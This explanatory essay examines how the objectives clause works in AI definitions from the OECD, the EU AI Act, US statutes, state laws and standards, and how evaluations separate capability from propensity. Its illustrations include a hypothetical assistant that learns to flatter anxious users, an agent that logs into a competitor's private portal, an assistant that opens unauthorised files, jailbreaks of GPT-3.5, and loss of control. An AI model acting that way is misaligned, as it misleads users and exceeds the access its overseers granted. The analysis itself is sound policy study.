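# How legal definitions and AI benchmarks treat the goals a system pursues

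## Capability, goals and propensity

Definitions of artificial intelligence (AI) from governments, standards bodies and researchers differ in whether they include a system's goals. Some describe an AI system as a machine that works towards objectives. Others describe only performance, such as the range of tasks a system can complete, or use the amount of computation used to train it as a rough substitute for performance. The choice matters in practice because a legal definition of AI determines which products a law covers, and a legal definition of harm determines which incidents a company has to report. Similarly, a test of an AI system supports conclusions only about what the test measures.

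Ordinary talk about what an AI system "can" or "wants to" do conflates skill, inclination, opportunity and the aim behind an action. A locksmith may have the skill to open a neighbour's front door but no inclination to do it, and no opportunity today because the tools are locked in the van. All four concepts have counterparts in AI systems, although the word "goal" can refer to more than one thing in an AI system.

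### Three meanings of a system's goal

An email program may include a writing assistant, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text). If a user pastes in a job application letter and asks for corrections, finding the mistakes is the *assigned goal*, the task a person gives the system when using it.

The *training objective* is the mathematical quantity that the developer trains the system to increase or reduce. A typical assistant has had at least two. The developer first adjusts the model to reduce its error in predicting the next word of existing text, and later to raise a score used as a proxy for human approval of its answers. Neither quantity is specific to job applications.

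A *learned goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour shows it is pursuing, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the assistant praises a weak letter when the user sounds anxious but corrects the same letter when the user sounds confident. That pattern suggests a goal such as pleasing the user, which the approval score rewarded but the request for corrections did not include. A single flattering reply would be weak evidence, since it might only be a habit of phrasing. If the assistant finds new ways to please users when the old ones stop working, a goal becomes the better explanation.

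The user's request, the training objective and the outcome that the finished system pursues agree most of the time, so one word is usually enough for all three. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe how they can differ. In specification gaming, a system increases the value of its objective function (here called the training objective) in a way that technically satisfies its instructions but defeats their purpose. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a different goal from the one its developers meant to teach. A statute that uses the word "objectives" without qualification could therefore refer to any of the three.

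### Capability

A *capability* is what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, under stated conditions. Philosophers have analysed human ability this way since the early twentieth century, saying, for example, that a woman can swim if she would swim were she to try. An AI model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across many instances of the task whenever its output is directed at the task.

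The word "reliably" excludes luck, since a program that prints random numbers will eventually print a correct sum. The conditions matter because the same model performs differently depending on how a person words the request and what tools are available, so a claim that a model can do something is incomplete without them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) lists what a tester has to specify: the means of access to the model, its settings, any auxiliary tools, the limit on how much text it may process and, where relevant, the hardware.

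The condition about trying is needed because success or failure at a task is weak evidence of a model's ability if the model did not attempt the task. A model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one, and a model that has memorised the answers to an arithmetic test will score full marks without doing any arithmetic.

Here, a system is "trying" to do a task if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which implies nothing about will or consciousness. A tester can check this by changing the input. If the assistant is correcting the letter, moving a spelling mistake from one word to another should change its corrections, and replacing the applicant's name should not. The tester can discard the outputs that fail this check and count successes among the rest. But in translation almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change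 to make. Behaviour alone also cannot distinguish two aims that always lead to the same output, and a tester who has to discard nearly every output is left with very little evidence.

The definition of capability implies a goal, even where the word does not appear, because something has to direct the system at a task before its success or failure counts. In an ordinary benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule), the person who writes the question sets that goal. The score measures how well the system pursues a goal someone else chose, and gives little indication of what it would pursue under a different instruction or none.

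### Propensity and affordance

A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when several actions are open to it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) illustrates this with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. The model usually declined politely when a user asked for harmful or discriminatory text, but it could still produce such text, as users showed when they "jailbroke" it by finding wordings that got round its refusals. A regulator could learn about the model's propensity from the refusals, but almost nothing about its capability.

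More of a capability helps, or at least does no harm, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a system trying to maximise its average winnings should take the second option. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both can do the arithmetic. The same paper describes a system that is excellent at assigning staff to tasks but favours one sex or age group, and so produces worse and less fair rotas than it could. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted models' behaviour better by using measurements of both capabilities and propensities than by using either alone, which is good reason to treat propensity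 as a separate quantity.

A propensity need not involve a learned goal. For example, a preference for long sentences is a propensity, but it does not suggest that the system is pursuing an outcome. Evaluators interested in learned goals still usually start by looking for propensities, because those goals affect how a system tends to behave.

An *affordance* is something in a system's setting that lets it act, such as internet access, a software tool or computing power. Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances, and reachable capabilities also include what it could do after obtaining more. In their example of a reachable capability, from the time of GPT-4, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may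 still get the right answer if it has a web browser, because it can find an online calculator. Connecting an old model to a new tool can therefore change what it can do without further training, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors examine decisions to make such connections as well as the models themselves.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) add permissions, the authorisations that govern how a system may use its affordances. The email assistant's connection to the mail server is an affordance, and a rule that the user must approve each message before it is sent is a permission. Stix and colleagues base their advice to policymakers on such external factors because they think too little is known about how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a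 system.

### The orthogonality thesis

If very capable systems all ended up with similar, benign goals, a law could measure capability and ignore goals. The best-known argument against relying on this is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only what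 is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent system whichever goal they liked.

The main objection to the orthogonality thesis concerns the word "intelligence". In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But they point out that the usual warning about superintelligent AI concerns general intelligence, something like human intelligence but greater. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes give them up. A system that far exceeds people in every domain should be able to do so too, so its goals may not stay fixed as its intelligence grows.

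Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system needs a standard by which to reflect on its goals. A system that makes paperclips and considers protecting ecosystems instead can judge the change only by its present goal. It will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always mean keeping that goal. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a more powerful AI offering it a huge number of paperclips to change its goal. He leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover and act on. Bostrom had tried to make the orthogonality thesis independent of that question, arguing that a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths.

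One can also accept the orthogonality thesis but doubt that it shows much. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that writers establish only a theoretical possibility and then treat it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Something similar may be true of language models, which learn facts and attitudes from the same human writing.

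These are reasonable objections to using the thesis as a forecast. They are weaker against the modest version that matters for legal definitions and benchmarks, which is that a high score on a test of competence does not show what goals a system will pursue. Even if intelligence and goals are correlated in practice, a regulator would need to know how strongly and in which direction before inferring one from the other.

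### Attempt and success

For a single opportunity to cause a particular harm by a deliberate act, the probability of harm is a product of two terms:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The first term is the probability that the system attempts the act, which depends on its propensities when the system chooses the act itself. The second is the probability that the act succeeds if attempted, which depends on capability and affordances. If the second term is close to zero, so is the product, so an evaluator who shows that a model would fail even if it tried does not need a theory of its goals. If success is nearly certain, the probability of harm is roughly the probability of an attempt. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that propensities will matter more as limits on capability no longer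 prevent dangerous behaviour.

The first term can be small and still matter. Suppose the email assistant handles a million tasks a day, tries to open a file it has no authority to read in one task out of 50,000, and succeeds in half of those attempts. It would make 20 attempts a day, and 10 would succeed. A tester who watched 1,000 randomly chosen tasks would have only about a 2% chance of seeing an attempt.

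Researchers who model criminal misuse use a longer version of the same product. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies out the number of people who would carry out a type of attack, how often each tries, the probability of success and the harm from a success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI:

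$$\Delta E[H] = (N_{\text{AI}} \times P_{\text{AI}} \times h_{\text{AI}}) - (N_0 \times P_0 \times h_0)$$

Here $N$ is the number of attacks, $P$ is the probability that an attack succeeds, and $h$ is the harm per success. The subscript 0 marks values without AI assistance. Suppose criminals launch 100 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of harm, for an expected annual loss of $2 million. If AI doubles the success rate and changes nothing else, the expected loss rises by $2 million. If AI also makes attacks cheap enough that criminals launch 300 a year, the expected loss rises by $10 million. A test that measured only the success rate would miss most of that increase.

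The attempt can come from a user, as in these models of cybercrime, although the system's propensities still matter because it may refuse to help. It can come from a designer who builds a system, such as an autonomous weapon, for a harmful purpose. Or it can come from the system itself, when it pursues a learned goal that neither user nor designer intended. Grey and Segerie classify the deliberate human cases as misuse and the last as misalignment.

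The two-term formula leaves out harm that no one attempts. Stix and colleagues warn that an ordinary malfunction could set off a loss of control even if researchers had worked out how to give AI systems the right goals. Grey and Segerie include a further category for damage, such as mass unemployment, that builds up across society without any one system behaving badly.

### Where a rule can refer to goals

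A law, standard or company policy on AI can refer to goals at four points, and "goal" may mean something different at each.

- **The definition of an AI system.** A reference to objectives here helps to decide what counts as AI at all. An assigned goal or a training objective may be enough to satisfy it, so it can cover a spam filter as easily as an autonomous agent.
- **The test for which models the rule covers.** Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models can use the range of tasks a model performs or the computation that went into training it. They could add a condition about goals or independent action, at the price of having to establish whether a given model meets it.
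- **The definition of harm.** The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, counts the pursuit of goals that designers or operators did not intend as one form of loss of control. The learned goal is the relevant one here, and somebody has to compare it with what people intended.
- **The required evaluation.** A rule can require developers to test what a model could do, what it tends to do, or both. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, for instance, lists propensities as well as capabilities among the possible sources of risk.

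## The objectives clause in definitions of an AI system

Most legal definitions of AI that governments have written since 2019 mention objectives, usually between a description of the system as a machine and a list of its outputs, such as predictions or decisions. Some drafters wrote that the objectives are "human-defined". Others wrote that they may be "explicit or implicit" and did not specify who or what defines them. Both wordings come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that produces policy standards for its member countries.

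The choice of definition could matter for a system that pursues a learned goal. No person defined the email assistant's goal of pleasing its users, though that goal may be implicit in how the developer trained the assistant. The assistant therefore might not fit a definition that mentions only human-defined objectives.

### The OECD's two versions

The OECD published its first definition in May 2019, in a non-binding recommendation on AI policy. It described an AI system as a machine that can produce outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The outputs it listed were predictions, recommendations and decisions that affect a physical or virtual setting. In November 2023 the OECD's council changed the objectives clause to "for explicit or implicit objectives". The new version also describes the system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", adds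 content to the list of outputs, and mentions that some systems adapt after deployment.

A background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* gives the clarification of a system's objectives as one aim of the change. The fuller explanation is in a memorandum, which the OECD's *What is AI?*, a post on its AI policy website, summarises. The memorandum sorts objectives into four groups that can overlap:

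- The developer writes the objective into the system, for example as an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes. Simple classifiers and game-playing programs work this way.
- The objective is implicit in rules. A driving system may have a rule that it must stop at a red light, with no mention of the aims behind the rule, such as avoiding accidents and obeying the law. The designer intends those aims all the same.
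- The objective is implicit in training data. A large language model learns to imitate the way people write, and the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".
- Nobody fully knows the objective in advance. A recommender system, for instance, may build up a picture of a user's preferences from feedback.

A language model belongs in more than one of these groups. The OECD notes that developers give such a model an explicit training objective, predicting the next word. It also uses language models as its example of objectives implicit in data. The 2023 wording therefore covers both training objectives and learned goals.

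Although the OECD removed "human-defined" from the definition, it still holds that a system's objectives, even implicit ones, always trace back to a human who began the development process. It adds that some systems can develop implicit sub-objectives, and that some set objectives for other systems.

An objective can be traced to a person who didn't choose it. The email assistant's developer caused it to learn to flatter users, but may never have wanted this or known about it. The OECD's claim that every objective has a human origin is therefore compatible with learned goals that nobody intended. The claim is more useful for deciding who is responsible than for finding out what anyone intended. The OECD deliberately left liability out of the definition, on the view that humans are ultimately responsible for harm, and if every objective originates with a human, nobody can escape responsibility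 by blaming the machine.

Tracing an objective back to a person also gets harder when AI systems instruct one another. A manager might ask an AI agent to research competitors' prices. That agent might tell a second agent to collect them, and the second agent might log in to a competitor's private customer portal to do so. The chain of instructions leads back to the manager, but no person chose to log in to the portal.

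### The EU AI Act and intended purpose

In Article 3(1) of its 2024 AI Act, the European Union adopted most of the OECD's revised wording. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The system must be designed to operate with some level of autonomy, and it may be adaptive. This definition has applied since 2 February 2025, and software that does not meet it is outside the Act's rules on AI systems.

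The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide Article 3(1) into seven elements, and objectives are the fourth. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But companies and national regulators will probably start from the guidelines, since they are the only official explanation of the clause.

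The Commission describes explicit objectives as clearly stated goals that the developer encodes directly into the system, such as a cost function to minimise or a cumulative reward to maximise. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, which brings the description close to that of a learned goal. The Commission does not repeat the OECD's view that every objective has a human origin.

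An objective does not have to be active all the time. The European Commission considers a system's whole lifecycle, including both development and use, and accepts that some elements of the definition may be present in only one phase. This helps a system such as a spam filter meet the definition. During training, the filter's settings change to reduce its errors on emails that people have labelled. Once in use, it may simply apply those settings without minimising errors any longer.

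The Act has a separate term, "intended purpose", for the use the provider has in mind. A recital (a paragraph in the Act's explanatory preamble) states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The European Commission explains that objectives are internal to the system, while the intended purpose is external and includes the setting where the system will operate.

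Its example is a company's virtual assistant, whose objectives might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose might be to help one department carry out certain tasks. To serve that purpose, the documents may have to meet requirements on length and formatting, and employees may have to limit their questions to the department's own subject. Whether the assistant serves its purpose also depends on the data it uses, its instructions for use and how the company fits it into customer service. The assistant could therefore meet its objectives but not serve its intended purpose, for example by giving accurate answers from a manual that the company has since replaced.

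The example does not quite fit the Commission's definitions. Accurate answering is a performance target that the developer may never have encoded as a cost function. Nobody would need to deduce it from the assistant's behaviour, because the product specification would normally include it, so it most resembles an assigned goal. Within two paragraphs, the Commission has used "objectives" to mean a training objective, a learned goal and an assigned goal.

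This looseness causes few problems for the Act, because objectives only help determine whether software is an AI system. The definition requires an objective but sets no conditions on its content, so an assistant that has learned to flatter its users still qualifies. Many of the rules for high-risk systems depend instead on intended purpose. For example, software that a provider intends for sorting job applications is high-risk largely because of that use.

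### Two definitions in US federal law

Congress wrote the older of its two definitions for the Department of Defense. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year lists five things that the term "artificial intelligence" includes. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, reprint the full text. In shortened form, the five limbs are:

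1. a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience;
2. a system that solves tasks calling for human-like abilities, such as perception, planning or communication;
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task;
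5. a system designed to act rationally, including a software agent or robot that "achieves goals" by perceiving, planning, learning and acting.

Only the fifth limb mentions goals. Mark Dalton, who analyses the section for Cavello and colleagues, links this limb to the rational-agent approach in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. The limb covers systems designed to act rationally and includes an agent that achieves goals as an example, so a system does not have to pursue goals to qualify. Congress did not specify whose goals it meant. The first two limbs refer to tasks, which suggests that somebody assigns them, but they give no more detail.

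The newer definition comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and is now in the United States Code at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). Congress took the OECD's 2019 wording, including "human-defined objectives", and added that the system must perceive real and virtual environments, turn those perceptions into models, and use the models to formulate options for information or action. Congress has not updated the definition to match the OECD's 2023 revision.

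Both definitions are still in use. Nathan Walker, another contributor to the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, reports that Presidents Biden and Trump used the newer one in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. But the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office refer to the defence definition. Walker considers those references a mistake, and he wants Congress to replace the 2020 wording with something closer to the OECD's current text.

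### The limb that disappeared

In June 2026 the US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan revived the defence definition in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft of a law on the most powerful AI models. The draft repeated the first four limbs almost word for word and omitted the fifth, the only one that mentioned goals.

The omission would probably have had little effect on which systems the law covered. The list begins with "includes", so it is not exhaustive, and its items overlap so much that a goal-seeking software agent would usually fit another one. Today's agents run on neural networks, which the third item mentions, and they act with little human oversight, which is enough to meet the first. The draft's main duties also did not depend on the list. They applied to developers of "frontier models", and the June draft based that term on a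 separate definition of an AI model, as a set of numerical weights that turn input data into output predictions, which does not mention objectives.

The draft's own definition did not mention goals, but the draft would also have kept in force the federal definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which refers to human-defined objectives. A later section would have amended that definition only to make "AI" a synonym for "artificial intelligence".

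A later version replaced the four limbs with a cross-reference. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, having developed it as part of the same package, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill gives "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" the meaning they have in 15 U.S.C. 9401, which restores the phrase "human-defined objectives" but not the goals limb.

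The *FRONTIER Act* defines a frontier model as a type of foundation model and a foundation model as a type of AI model, and through the cross-reference the meaning of "AI model" now depends on the 2020 definition. The bill is partly about models that evade their developers' control, but its key term therefore relies on a definition of a machine working towards objectives that humans define. A company could in theory argue that a model with aims of its own is not covered. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *US HB9925*, lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

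Other federal bills of 2026 rely on the same section. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) adopts the section's definition of AI by reference, and a substitute text for the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* would add "AI" to that definition as a synonym. Drafters find it easier to cite an existing definition than to reopen one, which helps explain why 2026 bills still rely on wording from 2019.

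### State laws

States have copied both versions of the OECD's definition. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 to protect consumers from discrimination by automated systems, follows the revised version. The act's definition covers any machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs "for any explicit or implicit objective". Colorado had postponed the act's implementation by March 2026, when Cavello and colleagues published their handbook.

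California used similar words in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. The text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, describes an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that can infer how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD wrote those words to describe an AI system, but California applies them to a model, which is only one component of a system. This makes the objectives clause harder to interpret, because a model without instructions or a user has a training objective and perhaps learned goals, but no assigned goal yet.

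The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026) uses the older version, repeating the federal definition of 2020 almost word for word, including "human-defined objectives". The legislature sent the bill to the governor with an effective date of 1 July 2026. The bill contains only the definition and creates no duties, penalties or regulator. It would place the definition in the state code's chapter on how to interpret other statutes, so the phrase could come up in disputes about laws that Mississippi has not yet written.

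### Technical standards

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terminology from the two main international standards organisations, defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". But it defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts "to achieve its goals". In the second definition, the goals belong to the agent, and the standard does not require a human to have set them.

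The standard defines autonomy more strictly, as a system's ability to modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. It ranks autonomy above full automation, in which a system can complete its entire mission unaided but cannot choose a different one.

Legal texts set a much lower bar for autonomy than ISO/IEC 22989 does. The OECD defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a process to it. The European Commission considers a system autonomous enough for the EU AI Act if it produces an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly. A spam filter meets the Commission's condition every time it sorts a message, but it is not autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989 because it cannot switch itself from sorting email to sorting photographs. A supplier could therefore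 be correct in calling a product "not autonomous" under the standard even though the product meets the Act's condition.

The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that can generate outputs "for a given set of objectives". NIST adapted the wording from the OECD and ISO/IEC 22989 but left out "human-defined", which the OECD removed ten months later. The word "given" still suggests that the objectives come from outside the system.

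The table sets the wordings side by side.

| Text | Words about objectives or goals | Mentions humans as their source |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | "explicit or implicit objectives" | No |
| Section 238(g), 2018 | "achieves goals", in one limb of five | No |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | "human-defined objectives" | Yes |
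| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | None in its own definition | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Refers to 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Yes |
| Colorado AI Act | "any explicit or implicit objective" | No |
| California SB 53 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | No |
| Mississippi HB 1723 | "human-defined objectives" | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989, AI system | "human-defined objectives" | Yes |
| NIST framework | "a given set of objectives" | No |

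### Criticisms of both wordings

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who assesses the 2023 definition for Cavello and colleagues, asks what an implicit objective is. She notes that in machine learning, an objective function is a mathematical expression that a developer generally defines explicitly, and that it differs from a person's high-level goal. She suggests that an implicit objective might be a step the system works out for itself. For example, a system asked for a sandwich might adopt the objectives of taking the bread out of the refrigerator and cutting it. But she is not sure the OECD meant this, and a person has still defined the overall goal.

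Uncertainty about what "implicit objectives" covers is reasonable. The OECD does mention sub-objectives, but its main examples are aims that lie behind rules or in training data, while the Commission means goals that an observer can deduce from a system's behaviour. The phrase therefore covers kinds of goals that differ in ways that matter for safety. Getting out the bread as a step in an assigned task serves the assigned goal, while flattering an anxious user is a learned goal that competes with it. The explanatory documents give the phrase some content, but Colorado's legislature copied the definition without them, which left the phrase unexplained.

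Mitchell also objects that the OECD has removed the human developer from its definition. She thinks this gives AI systems a "mystique" and encourages hype, and that the definition should have said more about people, for example by mentioning the human-created data on which developers commonly train these systems. The OECD does say in its commentary that every objective traces back to a person, but a judge applying a state statute might never consult the commentary.

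A better reply is that a law can deal with people outside its definition of an AI system. Colorado's act defines "developers" and "deployers" separately and places its duties on them, so someone who builds a harmful system there does not escape the law just because the definition of the system does not mention builders. Nicholas Garcia writes in the introduction to the handbook by Cavello and colleagues that companion terms like these are often as important as the definition of AI.

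Walker criticises the older wording for nearly the opposite reason. He sees the value of "human-defined objectives" as a reminder of human responsibility, but argues that developers increasingly design AI agents to define their own intentions and work semi-independently. Christine Custis, who covers the OECD's 2019 text in the same handbook, gives the example of Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. People write a set of principles, and AI models then use them to guide the training of another model. Custis suggests that principles are at least one level more abstract than objectives. On that view, it is debatable whether a human has defined the finished model's objectives.

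A literal reading of the US statute answers much of this. Congress described a machine that *can* make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. An agent that also sets its own aims can still do so whenever someone gives it a task, and it still meets the definition while it pursues other aims. A system would fall outside the definition only if it could not work towards any objective a person gave it, and few developers would have a reason to build such a system. The same reading answers the theoretical argument about frontier models under the FRONTIER Act, at least for any model that can follow instructions.

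Walker proposes the wording "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", which leaves open how indirect an objective may be. If an objective qualifies whenever a person began the process that produced it, then every objective of every artificial system qualifies, as under the OECD's tracing argument, and the phrase does not narrow the definition. A narrower reading, which might for example require the objective to be a step towards a task that a person assigned, would cover the agent that fetches the bread but not the assistant that learned to flatter. A drafter who wants to cover unintended goals would do better to name them in the part of the law that deals with harm.

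### Whether the clause excludes anything

The European Commission's guidelines describe types of software that fall outside Article 3(1), and none of the reasons they give concerns objectives. Software that operates only under full manual control is excluded because it lacks autonomy. The Commission excludes four other groups because of their limited capacity for inference: systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, basic data processing such as database searches and ordinary spreadsheets, programs that rely on classical heuristics (rules of thumb), and simple prediction systems.

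Much of this excluded software has an objective, and often a clearer one than a chatbot has. One of the Commission's examples is a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. An average is the solution to an optimisation problem. If $y_1, \dots, y_7$ are the week's temperatures, the best single guess $c$, in the sense of the smallest total squared error, is the value that minimises

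$$L(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} (y_i - c)^2$$

Setting the derivative, $-2\sum_{i=1}^{7} (y_i - c)$, to zero gives

$$c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} y_i$$

which is the ordinary average. For temperatures of 10, 12, 11, 13, 14, 12 and 12 degrees, the average is 12 and the squared errors add up to 10. A guess of 13 would increase the total to 17. A developer could write the program as an instruction to minimise $L(c)$, and optimising a cost function is one of the Commission's own examples of an explicit objective. The program would satisfy the objectives clause and still fall outside the definition, because the Commission regards its performance as too basic.

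People also disagree about whether chess programs infer, though nobody in this disagreement doubts that the programs have an objective. The European Commission excludes from its definition a program that combines minimax, a method of looking ahead through possible moves on the assumption that the opponent will make the best replies, with a formula for judging positions. The OECD treats Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as an AI system that "may perform very complex reasoning", although it too relied on search and on knowledge that engineers supplied. Mitchell agrees that people call Deep Blue AI but denies that it infers anything, and concludes that the OECD's definition wrongly leaves it out.

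So "infers" does far more than "objectives" to separate AI systems from other software, though it does not draw a clear line either. The European Commission admits that the optimisation systems it excludes have the capacity to infer. It excludes them because they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this. It also lists search methods among the techniques that can make a system AI, yet excludes a chess program that works by search. In effect, the Commission is judging how sophisticated the software is, which is a question about competence.

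Mitchell also objects that "infer" means to reason or form a judgement outside machine learning, so using it in a definition encourages people to believe that the machine thinks. She argues that the OECD's wording covers traditional weather forecasting, which calculates predictions from sensor readings and the equations of physics, and which people do not generally consider AI. The Commission would exclude at least some forecasting software, such as physics-based models of the atmosphere that use machine learning only to run faster.

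The objectives clause has no larger role in the American texts. Colorado's act exempts products such as calculators, spell-checkers and video games from its high-risk rules unless they make "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing or credit, so the exemption depends on the effect of the output. Dalton complains that section 238(g) has no meaningful boundaries at all. The section's reference to goals cannot set a boundary, because a system can qualify under any of the four limbs that do not mention goals. He adds that courts have not significantly interpreted the section.

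If the EU deleted "for explicit or implicit objectives" from Article 3(1) of the AI Act, each of the Commission's examples would keep its current classification. The phrase would exclude software only if no one could deduce an objective from its behaviour. An observer can deduce one even for a thermostat, which seems to aim at a steady temperature. A simple thermostat still falls outside the Act, because it follows a fixed rule that a person wrote.

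## The EU's capability test for general-purpose models and its list of propensities

The EU AI Act also regulates AI models, the trained components inside chatbots, agents and other AI systems. Its strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model comes under those rules because of its capabilities, its reach or the computation used to train it, not its goals. Goals appear only in the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply.

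### How a model comes under the strictest rules

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and "is capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online guide to the Act. Developers must also be able to build the model into a variety of other systems or applications. The language model behind the email assistant would qualify, but a model that only filters spam would not. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release.

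This definition does not refer to objectives. The objectives clause in Article 3(1) applies to AI systems. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface.

Providers of general-purpose models have fairly light duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, unless their models also pose systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model can be classified as posing systemic risk in two ways.

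A model can qualify by having "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the leading models improve. The European Commission's *Article 51* calls for evaluating these capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks.

The Act also provides a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For a typical language model, a common rule of thumb puts the training computation at

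$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numerical settings) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and exceed it. The training objective does not appear in the formula. A developer could train two models of this size, one to correct its users and one to flatter them, and the presumption would apply to both.

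The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold or add others through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Under Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The amount of computation used in training predicts what a model can do much better than it predicts whether the model will deceive its users.

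The Commission can also designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities under the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training computation, the kinds of input and output, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

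The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. Autonomy is the criterion closest to goals, but it concerns how much a model does without human direction. An agent that carries out a long task as instructed could be just as autonomous as one that starts pursuing a different goal.

Goals therefore affect the classification only through benchmarks, where the tester assigns them. There is no obvious way for a model of modest ability and reach to be placed in the strictest category, even if it has a strong tendency to deceive people.

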